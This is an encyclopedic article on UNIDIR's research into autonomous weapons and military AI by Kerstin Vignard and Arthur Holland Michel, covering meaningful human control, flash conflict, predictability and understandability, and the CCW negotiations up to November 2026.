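# Kerstin Vignard and Arthur Holland Michel on autonomous weapons and military AI at UNIDIR

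## UNIDIR, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and the two authors

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, studies weapons and arms control for the UN's member states. In 2013 it began work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Kerstin Vignard led that work from the start. Arthur Holland Michel joined later as an associate researcher and wrote two reports for the institute, one on whether people can predict and understand military AI (2020) and the other on how data problems make autonomous systems fail (2021). Diplomats were the main readers of both reports. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, and UNIDIR's studies largely addressed the questions raised there.

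### The institute

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. The Secretary-General appoints its director, and the international lawyer Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021, according to UNIDIR's *Our people*. Voluntary contributions fund the institute. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) name Microsoft and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland as the backers of its security and technology programme at that time. All four governments are also parties to the CCW, so the institute's readers include some of its funders.

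An alumni profile of Vignard, the Maxwell School's *What's in a Name?* (2018), describes UNIDIR's mandate as helping governments to think about, discuss and decide on questions of security and arms control, which leaves little room for campaigning. UNIDIR has no vote in the CCW, whose voting states range from those that want a ban to those that want no new law. A paper that opened with a demand would probably alienate some of them. According to UNIDIR's summary of the first paper in its autonomy series, when the series began in 2014 governments were unsure what they needed to know, and not all of them agreed that the subject called for any specific policy. The paper therefore set out to frame the discussion. A 2017 primer on definitions took the same approach. The definition of an autonomous weapon that a state prefers depends on what worries that state, so the primer laid out the worries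 and the definitions side by side.

The institute's researchers take positions mostly on what machines and their operators can be relied on to do, and much more rarely advise on which treaty to sign. A 2016 paper on accidents concluded that pairing humans with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm, and that this should affect whether such weapons are considered acceptable. A 2022 report on the interfaces between operators and weapons ended with recommendations to the CCW's expert group.

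### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the parties to the CCW asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the treaty's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Any party may join the group, and non-party states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

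The group's early work produced a list of guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in 2019. The principles state, among other things, that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group could not agree on what to do next. In 2018 delegates were considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no further legal measures. The same options were still open in 2021, when the group twice failed to agree on a substantive report. Holland Michel's two reports came out during this deadlock.

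In 2023 the parties gave the group a sharper mandate, to agree on what a future instrument might contain "without prejudging its nature". This allowed states to work on the content of rules without first deciding whether the rules would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text", which he revised between sessions. By October 2025 it covered a working description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and restrictions, accountability, and ways to reduce risk. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) reported growing agreement that humanitarian law applies and that nobody can delegate human accountability to a machine. States still disagreed on how much to prohibit and on whether the measures should be legal or only political.

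The group had two more sessions scheduled for 2026, one in March and one in August and September, before it reported to the Seventh Review Conference that November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went into the conference with a proposal to open negotiations. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

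Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed on the last night. The majority had started with a mandate to "negotiate" a binding protocol. That became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and at about two o'clock an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that last phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone, leaving a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and judges the result harshly. The news agencies describe it more neutrally, as an aim of new rules by 2028 with their legal force undecided. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one can block a text, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer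 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The law behind the argument

States in the GGE agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Three of the law's rules come up constantly.

*Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, is indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere.

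*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test is what a commander could reasonably foresee when ordering the attack, regardless of what happened afterwards. For example, a munition might circle over an area for an hour and dive on the first enemy radar it detects. The radar is a lawful target, but whether the strike is proportionate depends on who is next to the radar at the moment of impact, and the person who launched the munition may have no way of knowing that.

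The third rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The British campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.) Each state conducts its own *weapon review*, and none has to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own military rules. According to Spazian and colleagues, delegates to the GGE complained that secrecy and differing national practices make the reviews uneven, and asked whether a weapon that keeps learning would need a new review each time it changed.

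### Kerstin Vignard

Vignard came to disarmament by accident, when a student placement in Geneva let her watch diplomats negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. She had been considering a career in public health. She completed a master's degree in international relations at Syracuse University's Maxwell School in 1996 and found a job at UNIDIR. According to The Org, an online staff directory, she started there in 1997, was editor in chief of the institute's journal *Disarmament Forum*, and was deputy director and chief of operations from March 2012 to July 2021.

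From 2013 Vignard led the project on "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies". The title avoids the phrase "autonomous weapons", and she told the Maxwell School that neither "killer robots" nor "fully autonomous weapon systems" was a helpful term. In her account, almost any function of a machine can be autonomous, from navigation to choosing a target, and the useful question is which functions should stay under human control.

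The project ran on expert meetings, short papers and events for delegates. One event was a 75-minute lunchtime session on 16 October 2014, supported by the Dutch and Swiss governments. According to the agenda, UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), Vignard opened the session with the Swiss ambassador Benno Laggner. Richard Moyes of Article 36 then presented "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over individual attacks. Hanne Eggen Røislien of the Norwegian Cyber Force applied the idea to cyberweapons, and John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems. The session brought together a campaigner, a military academic and a safety researcher, with diplomats opening and closing it, and this mix was fairly typical of the project.

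UNIDIR's documents show that Vignard supported the CCW talks from outside, by running the project that produced background papers for delegates and by bringing delegates and specialists together in person. The 2014 event was UNIDIR's own, backed by two governments, and gave her no official role in the treaty talks. The advisory work that the Maxwell School mentions was for UN expert groups on cybersecurity, a separate process.

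According to The Org, a commercial directory, Vignard has been a senior analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory since October 2021, working on international norms for the ethical, legal and social side of new military technologies. The Org also lists her as a research scholar at the university's Institute for Assured Autonomy and a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR. Its entries are weaker evidence than an employer's own page and can be out of date, so they are a better guide to her career after UNIDIR than to her position in late 2026.

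### Arthur Holland Michel

Holland Michel founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York State and co-directed it from 2012 to 2020. His first book, *Eyes in the Sky* (June 2019), is a history of Gorgon Stare, a Pentagon camera system that can watch an entire city from the air. He then became an associate researcher in UNIDIR's security and technology programme.

While at UNIDIR, Holland Michel was also a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit organisation in New York. He had that title by 20 April 2020, when the Council used it in a podcast listed on its profile page, *Arthur Holland Michel*. The research organisation CNA gave both affiliations in *A.I. in the Sky*, a podcast interview with him about the 2020 report. The Council still called him a senior fellow in April 2024 but now lists him as a former fellow.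 The Council's profile describes his UNIDIR post in the past tense and mentions research with the International Committee of the Red Cross and the London think tank Chatham House, without dates.

### The 2021 mapping paper

By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 studies on autonomy in weapons, more than most delegations had time to read. Alice Spazian, Holland Michel and Alisha Anand condensed them into a guide for the GGE. They took six topics from the group's discussions (definitions, the weapons' characteristics, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews), summarised what states had said about each, and listed UNIDIR's findings, with a footnote to the study behind each one.

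Spazian and colleagues, for example, say that autonomous weapons could be defined by the technology in the weapon, by the role left to the human, or by the tasks the machine carries out alone, and that states could combine these approaches. In a legal review, they say, the reviewer would have to forecast how the system will perform where its users intend to send it, model how it could fail and with what effects, check that the training and testing conditions resemble those places, and judge whether the people in charge could anticipate or respond to problems. They say existing testing methods would need a significant overhaul to support such a review.

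Their boldest statement is that systems which carry out every step of a mission autonomously are in all likelihood "neither technically feasible, militarily desirable nor legally permissible". They think limited autonomy could be both feasible and lawful for specific tasks and under specific conditions. These views come from table-top exercises that UNIDIR held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. The exercises gathered a broad sample of informed opinion but tested no weapons, and the judgement about feasibility reflects the technology of that time. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike on their own had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News. Such a drone does not perform every step of a mission alone, so its use is consistent with the experts' 2021 judgement, but that judgement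 is now a poor guide to what armies can build.

The guide summarises work by its authors' own institute, and Holland Michel wrote two of the studies it draws on, so agreement between the guide and those studies does not independently confirm either.

### Who wrote what

Spazian and colleagues mean the institute when they write "our work" and "we identified" about findings that go back to 2014, years before Holland Michel came to UNIDIR. But according to the note at the front of the guide, the individual authors are responsible for its views, not UNIDIR, the UN or the sponsors. Both conventions are normal in institutional publishing, and together they make it easy to credit a sentence to the wrong person.

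Holland Michel signed the 2020 and 2021 reports alone and the guide with two colleagues. Vignard's authorship is harder to establish because the early autonomy papers appeared in UNIDIR's name. UNIDIR credits her with drafting the seventh, on autonomous weapons and cyber operations (2017), and lists her among the expert participants in the first two, both from 2014. A participant in an expert meeting may have argued against the resulting paper. As project leader, she was responsible for the choice of subjects and the general direction, and the 2014 papers' emphasis on functions matches what she told the Maxwell School in 2018. This is evidence of a shared approach, but the wording of those two papers is UNIDIR's.

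## Vignard's case for starting from human control over functions

When UNIDIR's project on autonomy began, diplomats usually pictured a scale running from remotely piloted aircraft to fully autonomous weapons. But governments, manufacturers and experts put the same weapon at different points on it. UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which came out of a three-day expert meeting that March, gives two examples. The Royal Air Force described its Brimstone anti-armour missile, a widely used type of fire-and-forget weapon, as "fully autonomous". Many reports described the guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells as automatic, while other observers insisted that a person was involved in every engagement.

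UNIDIR proposed treating autonomy as a characteristic of a function rather than as a kind of object. One weapon has many functions, so an aircraft can navigate by itself while a person picks its targets. A diplomat who hears the aircraft called "autonomous" therefore learns very little without an answer to the question "Autonomous in relation to what function?" Few people object to autonomous navigation. More are uneasy about a machine that selects targets, and people worry most about the decision to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just grouped acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets under the name "critical functions", and UNIDIR encouraged states to agree on a list of this kind. Vignard led the project, but UNIDIR published the paper in its own name.

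### Seven variables

Knowing the function is not enough to judge a weapon. UNIDIR listed seven variables that limit or increase a system's autonomy, adapted from unpublished work by Kristian Hammond, another of the experts.

| Variable | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Goal-satisfying actions | Whether people set the goals and approve the plans, or the system generates and carries out its own |
| Predictability of behaviour | How far people can foresee the system's actions; simple surroundings, few possible actions and tight control all help |
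| Communication | How often people communicate with the system, and how precisely; vague instructions leave more to interpretation |
| Depth of reasoning | How complex the system's reasoning can be; limited reasoning means less autonomy and more predictable behaviour |
| Sensors | How finely the sensors tell objects apart, and how well the system combines their readings |
| Bounds on location | Where the system may operate, and how complex that place is |
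| Functions | Which actions are available, such as navigation, targeting or weapons release |

The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, since 1980. Guns of this type operate with little or no human control in real time, so the old scale would place them near the alarming end. They seem less alarming when judged by the variables, because people have fixed the goal in advance, the guns can do very few things, their targets are objects, and a warship at sea has little around it that the sensors could mistake for a missile. Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, has a similar profile. UNIDIR took the long use of such systems, with little public debate, as a sign that people accept them.

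Now suppose an army gives the same freedom to fire to a weapon in a city. The function is the same, but the sensors have to distinguish fighters from residents, and the surroundings change by the minute. An order to attack "armed men" needs interpretation in a street where policemen and shopkeepers may also carry guns. UNIDIR expected people to judge such a weapon very differently.

The comparison is persuasive, although thirty years without much debate shows that people tolerated the defensive systems and is weaker evidence that they were safe. The variables on the list are also unweighted, and one of them, predictability, depends largely on the others. The list makes it easy to distinguish a ship from a city, but it would help less with a munition circling over farmland with a village at one edge.

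The verdict applies to a weapon in a particular place, which is a practical problem because armies move their weapons. UNIDIR reported the worry that autonomous weapons would be used first in uncluttered places and later in complex ones, perhaps without a new weapon review. Soldiers in battle also tend to modify equipment to get round its safety features.

### Why technical definitions could wait

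UNIDIR advised states to set aside technical definitions in the first stage of the talks. Incompatible definitions already existed, and reconciling them would take a long time. A definition based on technical features would also be easy to evade. For example, if a treaty covered only weapons that keep learning after launch, a manufacturer could freeze the software just before launch and change nothing else. Once states agreed on which functions worry people, they would know what a later definition had to cover.

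UNIDIR had doubts even about the word "lethal", because it might exclude weapons that target only equipment, or machines that fire rubber bullets autonomously.

Critics could object that states cannot regulate what they have not defined, and that delay helps governments that want no rules. UNIDIR partly answered this by limiting its advice to the early discussions. But the CCW's experts were still arguing over a basic description in 2026, so starting from functions did not lead to quick agreement on one.

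### Control over what?

If functions matter most, states still need a way to say how much control people should keep over them. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) examined the most popular answer, "meaningful human control". The group Article 36 had coined the phrase and applied it to individual attacks. Others soon dropped the reference to attacks, and it became unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

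A crew can have one of these kinds of control without the others. For example, the crew of a munition that circles in search of enemy radars has some control over the weapon if they can call it back. They control its critical functions if someone has to approve the radar it selects. Control over the attack requires more, because someone has to judge the particular strike, at its place and time, knowing who is nearby. A crew that can recall the munition may know nothing about the radar it is about to hit.

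UNIDIR nevertheless thought the phrase useful. People without technical training can understand it, and it focuses attention on human responsibilities, which change more slowly than software. It also fits humanitarian law, which assigns responsibility to people, and it leaves room for ethical objections that the law may not yet cover.

"Meaningful" is subjective. It might mean having enough time to stop an attack, or exercising judgement about it. "Control" is not much clearer. Some people think an operator must monitor the system and make every critical decision. Others think designers can provide enough control by building a reliable machine, even if nobody supervises each attack. A campaigner for a ban and a navy with automatic missile defences could therefore both endorse the phrase.

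UNIDIR discussed eight parameters that shape human control: the weapon's function, limits on space, limits on time, predictability, the type of target, whether the weapon moves, the standard of legal compliance, and verification. Time limits have precedents in a 1907 Hague convention, which restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and a CCW protocol, which does the same for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. UNIDIR was not sure that time limits would work for autonomous weapons, because a system might reactivate itself at the end of each period, and nobody could easily check on one that was out of radio contact.

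In discussing predictability, UNIDIR separated a system's behaviour from its effects. A weapon may do what its programmers expect and still surprise the commander because of what is in the street that day. Since no machine works perfectly, the compliance standard raises the awkward legal question of whether states would accept a weapon that they knew would sometimes break the law. A soldier who breaks the law can face punishment, which has no real equivalent for an object.

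UNIDIR also considered dropping "control" and asking only how predictably a weapon would comply with humanitarian law. The advantage is that engineers could, at least in theory, measure this before deployment. But test conditions may not match the battlefield, and the software would have to use data as a proxy for legal judgements. UNIDIR's example was an algorithm that classifies every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant.

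### Does the phrase need a definition?

UNIDIR suggested that meaningful human control might never need a precise definition. Humanitarian law already uses the terms "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them, and lawyers can still apply them.

In a footnote, UNIDIR acknowledged a problem that the defence analyst Paul Scharre had raised. Someone had proposed minimum standards for meaningful control at the CCW meeting in May 2014, and Scharre noted that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail them. Either the standards were too strict, or people had been content with less control than the phrase "meaningful control" implies. Leaving the phrase undefined avoids this problem only because it doesn't settle which weapons meet the standard.

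Scharre's objection defeats that particular standard but not the general idea. It does weaken the comparison with "unnecessary suffering". When states wanted to rule out blinding lasers in 1995, they wrote a separate CCW protocol rather than rely on the general term. The phrase "meaningful human control" can probably organise a discussion without a definition, which was UNIDIR's main claim for it. A binding rule would need at least agreement on what must be controlled and a minimum standard that a weapon could fail. UNIDIR said that states would have to work out how such control operates in practice before building a norm on it.

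Scharre also pointed to a few mobile weapons that choose specific targets without human approval, including the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area. The technology was fairly accessible, yet few countries had deployed it, and Scharre thought it worth asking why. One possible reason, found in UNIDIR's framing paper, is that many armed forces have been centralising their decisions because a bad strike can do political damage, and a machine that decides on attacks runs against that trend.

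### Cyber operations and "flash conflict"

The 2014 papers treated weapons mainly as physical systems. Vignard turned to their software in a 2017 paper on cyber operations, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, which has the same main title as the study of human control. Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate UN expert groups. Unlike the open CCW group, the cyber groups had only 15 to 25 member states and met in private, without even other governments as observers. Different officials followed each process, usually from different parts of their foreign ministries, and the cyber groups did not discuss meaningful human control or weapon reviews.

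Vignard was concerned that both processes would miss how the technologies affect each other. Hacking is an obvious countermeasure to an autonomous weapon, and every weapon of a class may share the same software flaw. An enemy also has more time to exploit a flaw in a weapon that loiters for days out of contact. Even without an attacker, two systems can interact in ways that neither designer foresaw.

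Her simplest example comes from online bookselling. Two sellers each let an algorithm set their price for the same biology textbook, and a book that normally costs less than $40 reached more than $23 million before anyone noticed. This could happen without either program malfunctioning. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other always charges 27% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so about 58 rounds would raise it from $40 to $23 million.

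A military version might involve two air-defence systems on a tense border. One responds to a nearby drone by switching on its targeting radar. The other classifies the radar as preparation for an attack and sends more drones, which raises the first side's threat level. Each system has followed its instructions correctly, and the exchange could escalate to firing before an officer understood it. Vignard called this a "flash conflict", after "flash crashes", the sudden market falls caused by trading algorithms. An attacker might also set one off deliberately, and one could start between different systems within a single army.

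The evidence for flash conflict is an analogy with financial markets. Trading algorithms interact constantly through a shared price, whereas rival forces meet less often and a commander can withhold permission to fire. The market cases show that programs that each work correctly can together produce a disaster, but not how likely this is in war. That likelihood depends heavily on whether people have delegated the decision to fire.

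Vignard did not want to merge the two UN processes, because cyber operations raise difficulties about what counts as "territory" or an "armed attack" under the UN Charter that physical weapons mostly do not. She asked the CCW's members to bring in more computer scientists and to remember that anything they agreed about human control could also affect cyber operations.

### Regulating decision aids

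Vignard's 2017 paper also mentions "autonomy at rest", meaning software that sorts intelligence or advises commanders but does not fire weapons. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli et al., 2020) is mainly about these decision aids, which Holland Michel later wrote about too. Vignard wrote it with Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the philosopher David Danks and the former Canadian ambassador Paul Meyer.

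Persi Paoli and colleagues begin their case for regulation by pointing out that armed forces do not treat decision aids as weapons, so the software can enter service quickly and with less testing. They argue that leaving the final decision to a person offers less protection than it seems to, because that person may be acting on a distorted picture. A program that flags "hostile action" has to apply a vague category, and may flag behaviour that another observer would call helpful. Some users trust the output without question, while others reject it because it came from a machine. Opponents can also tamper with the software's inputs. In one experiment, researchers altered the surface of a plastic turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle.

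The authors apply four traditional aims of arms control: stability, safety, legality and efficacy (whether states have enough incentive to comply). They argue that arms controllers have usually treated accidents as a safety problem and escalation, which threatens stability, as something governments choose. But escalation can itself be an accident if commanders rely on software they do not understand.

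They thought a new treaty on military AI unlikely in the near future and looked for things that states could do sooner:

- States could agree to count decision aids as "means or methods of warfare", which would bring them under the duty to review new weapons.
- Export controls could cover AI chips, the equipment that makes them, or cloud computing, since algorithms are too easy to copy.
- A national directive could define terms and assign responsibility from development through to use.
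- Governments and companies could write technical standards together.
- Governments could publish their rules for decision aids, as a way of building confidence with rivals.

Persi Paoli and colleagues expected the voluntary measures to have the best prospects but conceded that they can be hard to verify and enforce. Extending weapon reviews to decision aids is more attractive legally because the duty to review weapons already exists, but the new reviews would be as secret and uneven as weapon reviews are now.

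### The 2026 draft text

The CCW's draft text covers weapons and not decision aids, but its description of the weapons has much in common with the 2014 papers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version that delegates took into their final year of work, describes one or more weapons combined with other technology so that together they can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. It names functions and sets no technical threshold. It also leaves room for later changes, much as UNIDIR had advised.

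Individual words in the description caused long arguments. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair put "identify" back in and added a sentence to calm fears that this would narrow the description. Under that sentence, a weapon still fits the description even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The word "lethal" was also troublesome, as UNIDIR had predicted. The December draft covered weapons used only to damage objects or injure people, but a later version added "with lethal force". Israel welcomed that change, according to a UN transcript.

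The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) had treated a similar phrase in an earlier draft as another name for meaningful human control. Several of the draft's measures on human control resemble UNIDIR's parameters. The draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it or that it can disable itself.

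The word "should" matters here because the draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, but does not prohibit weapons merely because they lack human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for prohibiting weapons on that ground.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the deletion of a provision in an earlier draft under which states were to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. The four qualities were back by July 2026, but according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), they now applied to the weapon's "operation and functioning" rather than its effects. UNIDIR drew the same distinction between behaviour and effects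 in 2014. It matters for testing because engineers can examine much of a weapon's functioning on a range, while its effects depend on where somebody uses it. The July draft kept the ban on unforeseeable effects as a separate paragraph.

The ICRC found two serious omissions in the July draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be military targets only while they are used as such. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon detects it. UNIDIR had raised the difference between human and material targets in 2014 but had not recommended a ban.

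These similarities don't prove that UNIDIR influenced the draft. The ICRC, Article 36 and the Pentagon, in its 2012 directive on autonomy, had all written about functions or human control before UNIDIR published its papers, and UNIDIR cited all three.

### Why some states resist binding rules

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026, after further changes to the wording. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, calls the report heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that it left out some of the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

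Support for that step had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year earlier. During the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states favoured binding rules.

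Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint in March. Supporters of new rules reply that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, which may leave nobody clearly accountable for what a machine does. Turkey joined the September consensus, but its delegate said the text's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

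Turkey's statement supports UNIDIR's warning about subjective language. A flexible phrase made it easier for governments to agree on a text, and it also allowed Turkey to agree while denying that the phrase added anything to the law.

The same dispute ran through the Review Conference. Løvold describes a draft sentence under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the eventual promise to "elaborate" an instrument, binding or not, a "significant achievement", but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

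## Holland Michel on predictable and understandable military AI

By 2020 diplomats widely agreed that an autonomous weapon should do what its operators expect, and for reasons people can follow, according to UNIDIR's *Side event to the 2020 GGE on LAWS* (2020). They had not agreed on what this meant or how to check it. Holland Michel took up both questions in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which UNIDIR published on 22 September 2020, during a session of the expert group. The report covers all forms of military AI, including weapons. In the press release, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), Holland Michel said the aim was to bridge "the science with the policy".

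The report defines a black box as a system with known inputs and outputs but no visible process for turning one into the other. Much modern AI fits this definition because engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A neural network may contain thousands of artificial neurons, and no single neuron determines the result.

### Three kinds of predictability

*Technical predictability* is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in tests. *Operational predictability* is the degree to which people can foresee its particular actions in a particular setting. Holland Michel gives the example, quoted in Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), of a drone that maps a tunnel network by itself. The drone may be very reliable, but its operators do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot know which way it will turn. Holland Michel concludes that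 all autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability, because people build them to handle situations that nobody can anticipate in detail.

*Predictability of effects* concerns what a system's actions do to people and objects. An invented example shows why good test results do not guarantee it. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it will pick out 95 tanks and one truck. On a road with two tanks and 1,000 trucks, it will pick out about two tanks and ten trucks. Its error rates are the same as in testing, but most of the vehicles it targets are now civilian.

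All three are matters of degree. Wendell Wallach argued this about weapons in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), writing that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable and the rest is a matter of probability. Unpredictable behaviour can also be correct. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues define predictability as the degree to which someone can say what an AI system will do, and they count surprising correct results as part of the problem of unpredictability.

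### Understandability depends on the person

Understandability is how well a given person can grasp how a system works and why it acted as it did. The engineer who trained a drone, the soldier who launches it and the judge who later examines a strike will each understand it to a different degree. The soldier will also understand it less in battle than in a classroom. Spazian and colleagues, summarising the 2020 report, therefore say that neither understandability nor predictability is static or universally measurable.

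A system can be predictable or understandable without being both. Suppose the army in the invented example flies its tank-finding drone over the same desert for six months, and the drone's success rate hardly changes. The drone is technically predictable, because officers can forecast its performance there, but it is not understandable, because even the engineers cannot say which features of an image it relies on.

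Suppose, in another invented example, that a second drone follows one written rule, which is to attack the source of the strongest radar signal within 50 kilometres. A recruit could learn the rule in a minute, but nobody can say at launch which radar the drone will attack or who will be standing beside it. The drone is easy to understand, but its actions and effects are unpredictable, so replacing opaque software with simple rules would not solve the problem of unpredictability.

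The first drone's weakness is less obvious. Its good record applies to the desert, and its makers don't know whether snow or a new coat of paint would confuse it. Understanding how a system works is useful mainly when conditions differ from those in the tests.

### Before, during and after use

Holland Michel considers what predictability and understandability are each needed for before, during and after the use of military AI. *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021), a study of opaque AI and humanitarian law by Kwik and Van Engers of the University of Amsterdam, covers the legal demands at these stages.

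Before use, testers and legal reviewers mainly need technical predictability. A weapon does not have to be perfect to be lawful, and one malfunction does not make it unlawful. But reviewers of a complex system can never list every situation in which it might fail. Kwik and Van Engers compare understandability at this stage to the working that students show in an exam, from which the examiner can see whether they understood the problem or got the right answer by luck. Reviewers who find a weakness can still approve the weapon on condition that it is not used in certain circumstances.

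During use, the commander has to foresee the weapon's behaviour and effects, because the rule of proportionality depends on the harm that an attacker expects. Commanders have always had to consider wind and visibility, but with AI they may also have to consider how many people and vehicles are nearby and what the enemy might do to mislead the system. Kwik and Van Engers cite a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. One main cause was that its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

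Understandability matters most after something has gone wrong. An investigator must find out why the system behaved as it did, why that behaviour had the effects it did, and whether the people responsible could reasonably have anticipated them. States also have a legal duty to prevent violations from recurring, so an army that owns several hundred copies of the same weapon has to know whether they share the fault. The evidence may be gone, since some of these weapons destroy themselves when they hit the target.

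An investigation may also have to establish what somebody intended. Kwik and Van Engers draw on *US v. Coscia*, an American criminal case about a trader whose algorithm manipulated a market with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for this function. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the program had learned to place false orders by itself, convicting him would have been much harder. Similarly, a commander who did not know how a weapon worked could say that its unlawful behaviour was unforeseeable. An army that bought opaque weapons might therefore protect its officers from blame.

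Spazian and colleagues note that if the law required people to understand autonomous systems and anticipate their behavior, they might bear more responsibility for the effects than they do with conventional weapons.

### How much is enough?

Holland Michel did not set a single threshold for predictability or understandability, and the examples above suggest that doing so would be hard. The appropriate level depends on what the system does, who uses it, where, and for how long. If a mapping drone takes a wrong turn in an empty tunnel, it loses some time, but a wrong turn by an armed drone may kill someone.

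Kwik and Van Engers describe a system's surroundings by three features: how much of the relevant scene the system can observe, how many other people and machines are in it, and whether it changes while the system is still calculating. A city at war is difficult on all three counts, and it also contains opponents who are trying to deceive the system. The open sea is usually simpler, so a navy may need to know less about a weapon's inner workings to predict what the weapon will do there.

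Armies can also change the conditions of use instead of the software. The ICRC (2019), in a working paper based partly on a meeting of robotics and AI experts, argued that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because of its surroundings, but that limits on its task, operating time and area can make it less so. If the radar-hunting drone could search only two kilometres for five minutes, its operators might be able to check every radar in range before launching it.

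### What explanation methods offer

Another approach is to make the software explainable. Researchers were working on explanations for rule-based "expert systems" in the 1970s, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a large programme on "explainable AI" in 2016, according to ORF's *Managing Expectations*. Developers can either build a model that people can follow, which may reduce performance, or add a tool that produces explanations for an opaque model, though these explanations may be wrong.

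Heatmaps are a common tool of the second kind. They colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer. Holland Michel discusses a well-known example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a classifier was given a picture of a dog. The heatmap of the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky was remarkably similar to the heatmap of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. A heatmap can show which parts of an image a classifier used without showing why they support its answer. An officer who saw a heatmap highlight the barrel of a tank might therefore feel reassured without good reason.

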